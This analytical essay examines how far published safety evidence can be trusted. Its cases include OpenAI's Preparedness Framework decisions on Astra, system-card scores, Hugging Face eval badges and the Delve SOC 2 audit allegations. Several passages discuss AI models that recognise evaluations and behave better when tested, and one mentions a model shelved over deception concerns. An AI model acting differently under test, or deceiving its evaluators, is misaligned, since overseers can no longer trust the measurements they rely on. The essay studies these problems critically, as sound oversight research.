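OpenAI wrote the rule that it applied to Astra, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company can relax such voluntary practices more easily than legal duties.

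OpenAI was also changing the rule while the decision on Astra was pending. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. It had good reasons to do so, since the old text said little about what a Critical model would need, and the company was adding requirements, not removing them. But checking whether a company followed its rule requires a version that was fixed before the results came in. In the 1 September announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient but did not mention a finished revision.

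Two judgements led to the release of Astra, and OpenAI's interests differed in each. The first was that the model had reached the Critical threshold. This judgement brought delay and expense, so OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the model's abilities, although being labelled extraordinarily capable may also impress customers and investors. OpenAI's internal results were more alarming than some external ones. Irregular, an AI security company, tested Astra for OpenAI and found it much stronger than Sol. Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these results if it had wanted to avoid the Critical label.

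The second judgement was that the safeguards were sufficient, and here the company had an interest in a favourable answer. Some of the evidence was strong. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the model's restrictions on cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Outside organisations also tested parts of the system. Yet an improvement over the previous model doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the framework gives no figure for how small that risk must be. Its standard is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do.

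The same vagueness affects the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework's example of good evidence about deception is that a model shows "sufficiently minimal indications" of it. Even a reader who knew every score couldn't tell from those words whether the model should have passed.

Competition also affects these decisions. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, and a few days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if others carried on. OpenAI's framework applies a milder version of this reasoning by allowing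 the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

OpenAI also faced pressure to pause. Andrew Freedman, the head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and would have lost more of its researchers without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

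The timing made it comparatively easy for OpenAI to give up GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers had never used the improved model, and they still had GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the market for less than four weeks. OpenAI had also released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, just the week before. The decision would be harder if a model failed the same two evaluations when the company had nothing recent to sell and a competitor had just overtaken it.

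## Safety scores in model cards and system cards

Most of what outsiders know about a model's safety tests comes from the card its developer publishes with it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model and describe its intended use, its performance under different conditions and its limitations. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in practice cards mostly describe performance, while the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional and often thin. The leading developers now publish much longer system cards, with dozens of safety scores.

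### How Anthropic produced one score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. It is more than 200 pages long. One of its safety scores is the *harmless response rate*, the share of harmful requests to which the model responded without facilitating the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% through the API, which software developers use, and 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Several choices affected these scores.

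| Step | Anthropic's choice |
|---|---|
| Test set | Single harmful messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages |
| Model version | The final version of the model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched on |
| Safeguards | Monitoring off; no standing instructions on the API, and a near-final set of them on claude.ai |
| Grader | A deliberately strict standard |
| Aggregation | One percentage for all areas and languages |
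| Threshold | None given with the score |

The model gave a harmful response to 5.33% of the requests without the standing instructions and 0.47% with them. The instructions also changed how Fable 5.1 compared with other Claude models. On the API it had the worst score of the five models that Anthropic compared, and on claude.ai it was within 0.01 points of the best. A reader could use the same table to argue that Fable 5.1 is either safer or less safe than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model.

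A more lenient grader would have given the model's responses a higher score. In one test, the model refused to give a drug dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic counted many such responses as failures because of their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use.

An average can also hide a weak area. If all 16 areas counted equally, a hypothetical model that scored 97% in 15 of them and 60% in the last would score 94.7% overall, almost the same as Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances. A difference there matters much more to a company building an app for people with addictions than to one that summarises contracts.

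The test set covers only single messages. For suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on the API was 99.30%, but the model behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer simulated conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points. On claude.ai, the rate for longer conversations rose to 94%. The single-message and conversation rates aren't directly comparable because one lapse can fail a whole conversation. Still, a customer who saw only the 99.30% would know little about how the model handles a long exchange with someone in distress.

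A model could score 100% by refusing every request, so Anthropic also reports how often Fable 5.1 refused acceptable requests on sensitive subjects, which was 0% on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. The standing instructions prevented most of the harmful responses but also made the model refuse about one acceptable request in 300.

### Scores without a pass mark

Anthropic compares the 94.67% with earlier models' scores and explains the drop, but does not say beside the score what result would have stopped the release. Readers cannot tell whether the company considered the score a pass, or a fail that other safeguards made acceptable. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes testing the model without additional safeguards "to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar", but it also gives no number for the bar in that passage.

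If nobody sets a limit in advance, a developer can find a reason to accept almost any result. This is true even though the developer could reasonably argue that no single percentage should decide a release, especially when the grader is strict and the product has other protections.

Even when a test has a defined limit, its result can be inconclusive. Anthropic tested how well a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run a simulated influence campaign, and the variant scored within the range the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them, and because the campaign's targets were simulated people.

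Those are good reasons for doubt, but a high score cannot be entirely uninformative if a low one would have been reassuring. Let $D$ mean that the model is dangerous. Then

$$P(D) = P(\text{high})\,P(D \mid \text{high}) + P(\text{low})\,P(D \mid \text{low}).$$

The probability that a model is dangerous before a test is an average of the probabilities after each possible score. If a low score would lower that probability, a high score must raise it, though the rise may be small. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and that 99% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones get a high score. A high score then raises the probability of danger from 20% to only 24%, while a low score reduces it to about 1%. The test is useful for clearing models but rarely provides a useful warning, so a developer that relies on it for warnings needs a harder one.

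The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, made a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic card. He argued that if a model passes every test for a dangerous ability, the developer should either presume the model has it or admit that better tests were needed. In his view, Anthropic acknowledged the confusion and went ahead largely on impressions. He also objected that Claude models did much of the work of evaluating Claude, which raises the same problem as Grok's checks of its own articles.

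### When the tested version isn't the one in use

Fable 5.1's scores are for the model without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to the product. Testing this way is sensible because it shows what would happen if the other safeguards failed, but it probably makes the product look less safe than it is.

Testing the finished product can cause the opposite problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that when outsiders tested Claude Fable 5, the model declined some prompts and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers, so its scores blended the two models' results. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included these answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. These were tests of ability, but the same arrangement would complicate a safety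 test. A good blended score would describe the product correctly but could still be misleading about Fable 5 alone.

Scores from different cards can also be hard to compare. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, gave Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76%, while Fable 5.1's was 94.67%. Because Anthropic updates its tests between releases, these scores don't establish that Claude had become about four times as likely to respond harmfully. Comparisons within one card are more reliable because the developer has normally run the same test on each model.

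A published score may still change. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the test. It recorded the correction in a public change log, so readers could see that the earlier scores were wrong.

### Selective reporting and saturated tests

A developer can give a false impression without publishing a false score. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and the developer runs 20 tests that each involve some random error. The new model will do better on about ten. A card with only those ten results would show improvement on every test.

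A developer may drop a test because it no longer distinguishes between models, not to hide a bad result. Once nearly every model scores close to 100%, the remaining differences may be chance. If one model fails two of 1,000 prompts and its successor fails one, the score rises from 99.8% to 99.9%, but readers can't conclude much from that. OpenAI retired two of its tests for *prompt injection* because recent models were scoring near the maximum. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions for the model in outside content such as a web page. OpenAI named the tests and gave its reason for retiring them, so readers at least know what is missing.

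OpenAI built harder tests of how its models respond to harmful requests, using conversations in which its existing models had not yet responded well. It warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. Harder tests are more useful for comparing models, but their scores look worse. A developer that replaces tests its models almost always pass may therefore appear less safe than a competitor that keeps the easier ones.

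A score near 100% can also leave a substantial risk if an attacker can try repeatedly. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. If attempts succeed independently, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

$$1 - 0.9979^{100} \approx 19\%.$$

At the earlier rate it would be 98%, so the improvement is large, but the model is less secure than "99.79%" may suggest. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a model that resists one trick will probably resist it again. In some of its other attack tests, OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts by counting a success only if the model withstands every attempt in a given budget.

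### Safetywashing

Even a complete set of accurate scores may reveal little about safety if the tests mainly measure general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, compared models' scores on standard safety tests, or benchmarks, with their general capabilities. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present capability gains as progress on safety.

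Suppose that among existing models, scores on a truthfulness test rise by two points for every ten points on a capability index. A new model scores 20 points higher than the last one on the index and five points higher on the test. We would expect four of those five points from its greater capability alone, so one point might reflect specific work on honesty. If the developer advertised all five as the result of its safety research, it would be safetywashing.

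The five points still matter despite the correlation. A model that knows more makes fewer false statements, which helps its users whatever the cause. But more capable models can also do more damage when they misbehave, so developers need to know whether safety improves for reasons other than capability.

Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests, but its harmless response rate on the API was more than two points lower, so that rate does not measure capability alone.

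*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) applies the same kind of audit to claims about capability, covering 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. It cites Ren and colleagues' study as the closest to its own in method. It found that academic papers tend to test models already out of date. The median paper's models trailed the best available one by about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and only 18.4% of the full papers stated when the tests were run.

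Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the experiments with newer models, so they cannot show how many conclusions would change. But their findings are a reason for caution about safety results too, because a newer model may be safer or less safe than the older one a paper tested.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in real use, and a model that recognises the test might behave differently. Developers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI also says it limits what the company's alignment tests reveal about other situations.

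Let $m$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not recognise a test, $m'$ the rate when it does, and $a$ the share of tests it recognises. The test then measures

$$(1-a)\,m + a\,m'.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in real use and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, the measured rate is 3%. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1%. The developer would report a two-thirds reduction in misbehaviour although users would see no improvement. The measured rate can also be too high, since a model might behave worse in a scenario it takes to be fictional.

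To correct for this, a developer has to know both how often its model recognises a test and how its behaviour changes when it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has much more on the frequency than on the effect. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic linked test recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In cheema's view, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse. Without that, readers know to trust the scores less, but not how far or even in which direction to adjust them.

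### Scores and badges on Hugging Face

Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, a site many people use to download models, and the model's page usually serves as its model card. In February 2026, the company launched a feature that displays benchmark scores on these pages and collects them in public rankings. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) presents the feature as an answer to inconsistent scores in model cards, papers and testing platforms.

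Anyone, not just the developer, can submit a score for any model through a pull request, a proposed change that the model's owner can accept or close. The site may show several badges next to a score, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives the conditions for each.

| Badge | What it means |
|---|---|
| Verified | The test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service, using the testing software Inspect |
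| Community | Somebody submitted the score in a pull request that the owner has not accepted |
| Source | The score has a link to the test's logs or to an outside source |
| Leaderboard | The score has a link to the benchmark |

"Verified" therefore describes where a score came from. The badge protects well against invented scores, because a developer can't get it just by typing in a number. Hugging Face's announcement goes further and describes the badge as proof that others can reproduce the result. Neither meaning implies that anyone at Hugging Face approved the model or that the score was good, so even a model with a terrible score can be verified.

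The badge also did not cover safety at first. The three benchmarks Hugging Face listed as live at launch were MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE, which test knowledge and reasoning. A verified score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, does not show whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

The word "community" can also mislead by suggesting that someone independent tested the model. *Add community evaluation results for SWE-BENCH_VERIFIED*, an automated pull request from the Hugging Face employee nielsr, describes its scores as community-provided but adds that they came from the model's own card. A reader who found the same number in both places might think two separate tests had agreed.

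An outsider can add a bad result to a model's page without the owner's permission, but it may not stay there. According to Hugging Face, the model's owner can remove a disputed community score by closing the pull request. Owners can also hide results on their own pages, according to the guide from EvalEval, a coalition of researchers who study AI testing. Benchmark maintainers can hide models from their benchmark's ranking.

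Owners need some protection from mistaken or malicious scores, but this rule lets them decide which scores stay, even though they have the most to lose from bad ones. A visitor who sees no bad scores can't tell whether the model did well, nobody tested it or the owner removed the results. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the system keeps scores in Git, software that records successive versions of files. A determined reader may be able to see what changed, but most visitors will look only at the page.

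### What surveys of cards have found

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 498 had a card of some kind and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields.

Having a safety section is a low standard. According to the survey, these sections often consist of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test or an observed failure. Like process labels, these warnings are true of nearly every model, so they don't help anyone choose between models. The cards also rarely explain in a standard way how other AI models influenced a model, for instance by producing its training data, so a buyer may be unable to tell where its safety behaviour came from.

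Chae and colleagues also counted words related to safety and governance in each card. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts, while the developer's identity mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards used more safety terms than those for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If customers treated missing safety information as a bad sign, as the disclosure models assume, popular AI models should have fuller cards. The survey found no sign of this, but a word count is a crude measure because one detailed test can be more useful than 20 mentions of risk.

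*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses a proposed reporting format to study individual scores on a larger scale. Its database has about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which cover capability as well as safety. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for.

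Outside confirmation was also rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings may explain many of these disagreements, but readers can rarely check because the settings are missing. When developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers had filled in none of the fields for these settings and the outsiders had filled in 16.6%.

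These figures may exaggerate how little developers disclose. A database can miss a setting that a developer explained on page 60 of a system card. Reuel and colleagues were also promoting a tool meant to fill such gaps. But someone comparing many models cannot read hundreds of long documents, so details found only in those documents are of limited use to them.

The leading developers may also be disclosing less than before. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how open AI developers are, fell from 58 to 40, according to the 2026 AI Index, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor.

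### The developers' reply

Developers can answer critics that a card is a form of disclosure, and that nobody promised the model would have to pass every test reported in it. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub*, a public page of test results, describes the scores as "one part of our decision making" about safety. On this view, a poor score in a card has served its purpose once customers know about it.

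Recent cards give this argument some support because they include results that a company interested only in appearances would have left out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, when working as an agent without the product's extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. OpenAI counted the decline in its ability to monitor Astra's reasoning among the most important facts about that launch. Anthropic mentions Fable 5.1's weaker handling of harmful requests in the card's opening summary, where readers are most likely to see it.

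These checks pass the counterfactual test because the bad results changed what the public learned. Customers could also act on that information. After finding that problems in its child-safety tests were concentrated on the API, Anthropic advised developers who use the API to add their own safety instructions.

Publishing bad scores is a good defence against the charge that cards are pure display, but only for results that the developer chose to publish and readers can interpret. It is also a weak sign of commitment if few customers would leave because of those scores. A company may even gain credibility by admitting small faults, which could make readers less suspicious of tests it left out.

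Cards also cannot show how often a bad score stops a release, since developers normally publish them only for models they have decided to release. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, became public through a newspaper report.

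## Automated compliance reports and the Delve allegations

Unlike a system card, which the developer writes itself, a SOC 2 report includes the opinion of an outside accountant who is supposed to have tested the company's controls. Several software companies, including the San Francisco startup Delve, sell tools that prepare customers for these audits, and some promise to cut months of work to days. In a post titled *Delve*, a former customer writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the startup also wrote the accountants' conclusions. Delve denies this.

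### How a SOC 2 report should come about

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the SOC 2 standard. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a company can add any of four other categories: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The process might go like this for a company that sells payroll software.

1. Management describes the company's systems and lists its controls. One control might be that employees who leave lose access to customer data within 24 hours.
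2. The company gathers evidence, often with software. Here it would need the dates on which people left and the dates on which their accounts closed.
3. An independent accountant designs a test, picks a sample of leavers and compares the dates.
4. The accountant records the result. If one account stayed open for nine days, that is an *exception*, and the accountant lists it in the report.
5. The accountant forms an opinion on the controls as a whole. One exception may not matter much, but serious failures should lead to a qualified opinion, in which the accountant explains where the controls fell short.
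6. A customer reads the report and decides whether to trust the company with its data.

A finished report is an unusually detailed outcome label because it gives the standard, the tests and their results. The company writes the description and signs a statement that the description is accurate, but the test results and the opinion must come from the accountant. Under the AICPA rules that DeepDelver cites, the accountant must be independent in fact and in appearance and not take over management's responsibilities.

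### What software can and cannot automate

Software can do some of this work better than people. It can read the settings of a cloud account directly and repeat the check every day. It can also test every case, while an accountant would test a sample. Suppose the payroll company made 400 changes to its product during the audit period, and 20 of them went live without the required approval. An accountant who samples 25 changes has about a 27% chance of seeing none of the 20. A program that compares all 400 changes with the approval records will find all 20.

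The program can't detect whether the person who approved a change had looked at it. The accountant, not the program, should decide whether the controls suit the company's risks and whether an exception is serious enough to qualify the opinion, because the accountant has to answer for those judgements. Software can safely draft a description of the company's systems or suggest standard wording for a test, but nobody can honestly write the result of a test before somebody has looked at the evidence.

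A Type II report covers a period, while a screenshot shows a laptop's settings at one moment. According to DeepDelver, employees secured their laptops by hand and uploaded screenshots once, yet the Type II reports described daily workstation scans, with no exceptions.

The two sides disagree about how much Delve automated. DeepDelver counted 14 integrations that drew data from another company's system and more than 100 that were only forms for answers and screenshots. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* reports more than 120 "automated integrations and subservices". The counts may not cover the same things, since it is unclear what a subservice is.

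### Where the documents came from

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Inc. reports that Delve raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation in July 2025, and that Kocalar claimed more than 1,000 customers in January 2026.

In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed a few hundred Delve customers to say that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver, whose employer was one of those customers, compared notes with people at other customers and published the results in March 2026.

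Delve has given two accounts of the leak. In an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik said human error had made the spreadsheet public and assured them that their reports were valid. In April, Kaushik's *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* described a targeted cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretences. Both accounts could be true if an attacker took a spreadsheet that Delve had left open. An attack would be a reason to question DeepDelver's motives, but Delve treats the spreadsheet as genuine in both accounts, so the dispute is mainly about what the drafts in it show.

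### Evidence and conclusions written in advance

DeepDelver alleges that Delve's platform offered ready-made board minutes, a list of ten standard risks and responses to three imaginary security incidents, which customers could accept with a click. The author's company accepted minutes of a board meeting that never happened. Delve replies that these were templates that customers were responsible for revising.

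The default minutes, which DeepDelver reproduces, partly support both sides. They list standard topics and leave blanks for action items and the next meeting, so they look more like an agenda than a record. But the form also had fields for attendees, a date and the name of whoever approved the minutes. The platform made it very easy for a customer to create false evidence by filling these in without holding a meeting.

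Another allegation is harder to explain by templates. DeepDelver says that some of their colleagues had not completed their security training, device checks or background checks when the audit period began, but Delve marked these as complete anyway, with identical evidence for each person. In its response, Delve denies producing fake evidence but doesn't discuss this case.

The most serious allegation concerns the accountants' part of the report. Some leaked drafts contained the tests, their results and the accountant's opinion before the customer had supplied a signature, a company description or a network diagram. For one entry, somebody had typed "g" into most of the fields, apparently to try out the system, and the resulting draft also included an independent auditor's report. Another draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number under the opinion.

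Delve says that independent, licensed auditors issue all final reports and opinions. It says it gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for the customer to edit, and the auditors then test the controls. So even by Delve's account, a draft exists before the testing. That would be harmless if the draft contained only the description and the list of controls, but Delve does not explain why a draft would contain test results.

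DeepDelver rejects the possibility that the results were placeholders for the accountant to correct, because the final reports matched the drafts. For a company called Ziina, the only difference was the audit firm's digital signature. DeepDelver says the same was true of every other company in the spreadsheet, but shows only a few examples. A full comparison would be valuable because if accountants had tested hundreds of companies properly, they should have changed at least some of the drafts.

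Delve's staff also told the author's company that no customer had ever failed an audit. Writing the conclusions in advance would produce this record, but good preparation could too.

### What the matching text shows

In the post, DeepDelver reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about endpoint security (protection for laptops and other devices). A vague sentence about cloud infrastructure also appeared in 493, and one with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. To get these counts, DeepDelver took 575 leaked files, set aside 81 forms for another security standard, ISO 27001, and searched the rest for fixed sentences. This search doesn't measure how similar the reports were as a whole, although DeepDelver also found long identical passages when comparing individual reports.

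Delve replies that overlap in language is expected because most compliance platforms use a fixed set of controls and auditors supply the templates. This explains the shared sentences well. They would appear in nearly every report whether or not an accountant later tested the controls, so they are almost no help in judging whether that testing happened. They are a better reason to doubt the reports' descriptions of customers' systems, because DeepDelver found the same account of network security for customers of different cloud providers, with only the provider's name changed.

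Templates are a much weaker explanation for identical results. All 259 Type II reports in the leak stated that the accountant could not test certain controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, no company had suffered a security incident, made a significant change to key staff or lost a customer.

Let $h$ be the chance that a company makes no significant change to its key staff during the audit period. If companies are independent, the chance that none of the 259 makes such a change is $h^{259}$.

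| Chance for one company ($h$) | Chance for all 259 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7% |
| 95% | about 2 in a million |

Even 95% seems high for growing startups over three months, and for the findings to be true, none of them could have lost a customer either. Somebody almost certainly copied these findings from one report to the next. A few of the files may have been trial drafts, but hardly enough to change this conclusion.

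All 259 reports stated that the accountant could not test the cyber insurance control because there had been no cyber incidents. But an accountant can check whether a company has insurance by asking to see the policy.

### Trust pages with every box ticked

Delve also hosted *trust pages*, where customers listed their security measures for the public. DeepDelver says a new customer could publish a page with every control marked as complete before doing any work. The author's company did so and used the page to help close deals. The list was the same after the company had finished the process, although more than half of the measures on it were still not in place. If that is right, the page failed the counterfactual test, because the public would have seen the same list whatever the company had done.

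The post also compares 322 public trust pages of customers that listed only SOC 2, and all but one showed the same 51 controls. As with the shared sentences, Delve's fixed set of controls could explain this. The claim that the ticks appeared before any work was done rests on what the author and others saw inside the platform. By mid-January 2026, according to DeepDelver, Delve had redesigned the pages and no longer claimed to monitor the controls live, but a customer that had done nothing could still publish a full set of ticks.

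### Which fault the case would show

If the allegations are right, the main fault is that the reports contained results of tests nobody had carried out. Their scope would also be wrong. DeepDelver found that management's statement in the Type II reports claimed all five categories of the standard, while the listed tests covered only security.

If the accountants tested the controls but left the standard wording in place, the fault would be careless reporting or a weak check. Their working papers could show whether they did the tests, because these should record what each accountant inspected and when.

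The post also describes a different outcome when Prescient Assurance, an audit firm that DeepDelver considers serious, audited Lovable, a well-known AI coding company. Prescient's tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable, but the description of Lovable's systems still contained Delve's standard text, including security measures that Prescient had not tested. An independent accountant can therefore produce real results with the same software, but readers may wrongly assume that the accountant tested everything in the description.

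### Investors, customers and lawsuits

Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its public directory. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, confirmed the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. An investor's loss of trust is not a finding of fraud, though Y Combinator probably knew more about Delve than the public did.

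In his April statement, Kaushik called the posts a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. He also admitted that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had halted all automation related to audits. Delve offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses), and promised to label its templates as guidance.

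These measures address many of the weaknesses DeepDelver described, but they don't amount to an admission of fraud. A company that passes a re-audit can show that its controls work now. It may have fixed them since the first audit, so a pass would not prove that the original report was sound.

DeepDelver later published a video and Slack messages as further evidence that Delve had faked material for audits, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'*.

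Some customers distanced themselves within days. Lovable announced that it had moved to Vanta, a competitor, in late 2025, according to bsykes in *The Delve Scandal*. The software company Scape, by contrast, maintains in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and work independently of Delve. That may well be true, since a worthless report isn't evidence that a company is insecure.

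Two of Delve's customers had security incidents around this time. One was LiteLLM, whose open-source software was infected with malware. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that the other was Context AI, a startup that trains AI agents. Neither incident is strong evidence against Delve, because even a properly audited company can suffer an attack. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers, so if only 1% of them had a serious incident in a year, there would be 17.

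Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a post by a compliance vendor, describes five lawsuits filed within a week against Mercor, an AI training-data company, after a breach linked to the LiteLLM incident. The plaintiff in one, a proposed class action filed in California on 1 April 2026, claims that Mercor lacked basic security protections. A ruling on Mercor's security would not necessarily settle whether Delve's reports were genuine.

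Outside specialists treated the allegations as unproven. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that do not reflect real testing. In *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, the accounting firm Boulay presents the case as a reminder that companies need independent evidence that others can verify.

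### Why buyers did not notice

Many companies want a SOC 2 report because they can't close a sale without one, and vendors of compliance software advertise accordingly. Christina Cacioppo, the chief executive of Vanta, told Fortune (2024) that companies treat compliance as a cost but that it "should be a revenue-driver". In June 2026, less than three months after the Delve allegations, another vendor, Scytale, sent an LED truck around New York Tech Week to remind startups that a prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals*). A startup in that position wants the report quickly and perhaps cares less about how thorough it is.

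DeepDelver's company found that quite a few large customers who asked for a report never looked at it or at the trust page: "They just tick some internal box and move on." Others sent questionnaires and asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, which the company could not honestly provide, and it lost several deals as a result. Some buyers therefore discovered that one supplier could not support its claims, but they could not know that hundreds of other suppliers had almost the same report, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and each buyer normally sees only those of its own suppliers.

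Comparing the supplier's documents with one another would not have helped much. Delve's tool for filling in security questionnaires answered about 70% of the questions that DeepDelver's company received. Kaushik cites this figure as proof that the AI worked, but the tool took its answers from the company's policies, which were Delve's defaults and described measures the company didn't have. The policies, report, trust page and questionnaire could therefore all contain the same false claims.

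The supplier had little reason to correct them. DeepDelver admits that the company kept quiet about the false answers because it wanted the deals.

Still, a buyer who read a single report closely could have found reasons to doubt it. The stated reason for not testing the insurance control made no sense, and the security-incident finding was missing a word. The claim to cover five categories also didn't match the list of tests.

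The price was another clue for Delve's customers. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000 for SOC 2, but the company ended up paying $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if everything else had been free, the testers would have earned at most $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company received only an automated scan. In hindsight, DeepDelver sees many warning signs in the sales process, but the company wanted to finish quickly and took comfort from the better-known companies using Delve.

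The company spent about four hours getting the report, plus two hours per employee, or 24 hours for a firm of ten. When it later did the work properly, it needed more than 200 hours. In Spence's model, a credential is informative because it is harder for weaker applicants to get. Here, careless companies would have needed less work to get the report, and a company that put in the full 200 hours could have received the same one.

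## Who chooses and pays the checker

A company that needs a SOC 2 report normally chooses its own accountant and pays the fee. An accountant who reports too many exceptions may lose the client to a more lenient firm, whether or not either uses software. This conflict of interest is hard to measure because outsiders seldom know what an honest report would have contained. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat measured it by sending a second team to repeat the auditors' work.

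### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. The factory hires a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and files a report. On paper, the rules are strict. Audit teams need relevant degrees and a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose the right to audit.

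Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 factories subject to the rule in two industrial regions. They left 240 under the usual system and randomly assigned 233 to a reformed one, which had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
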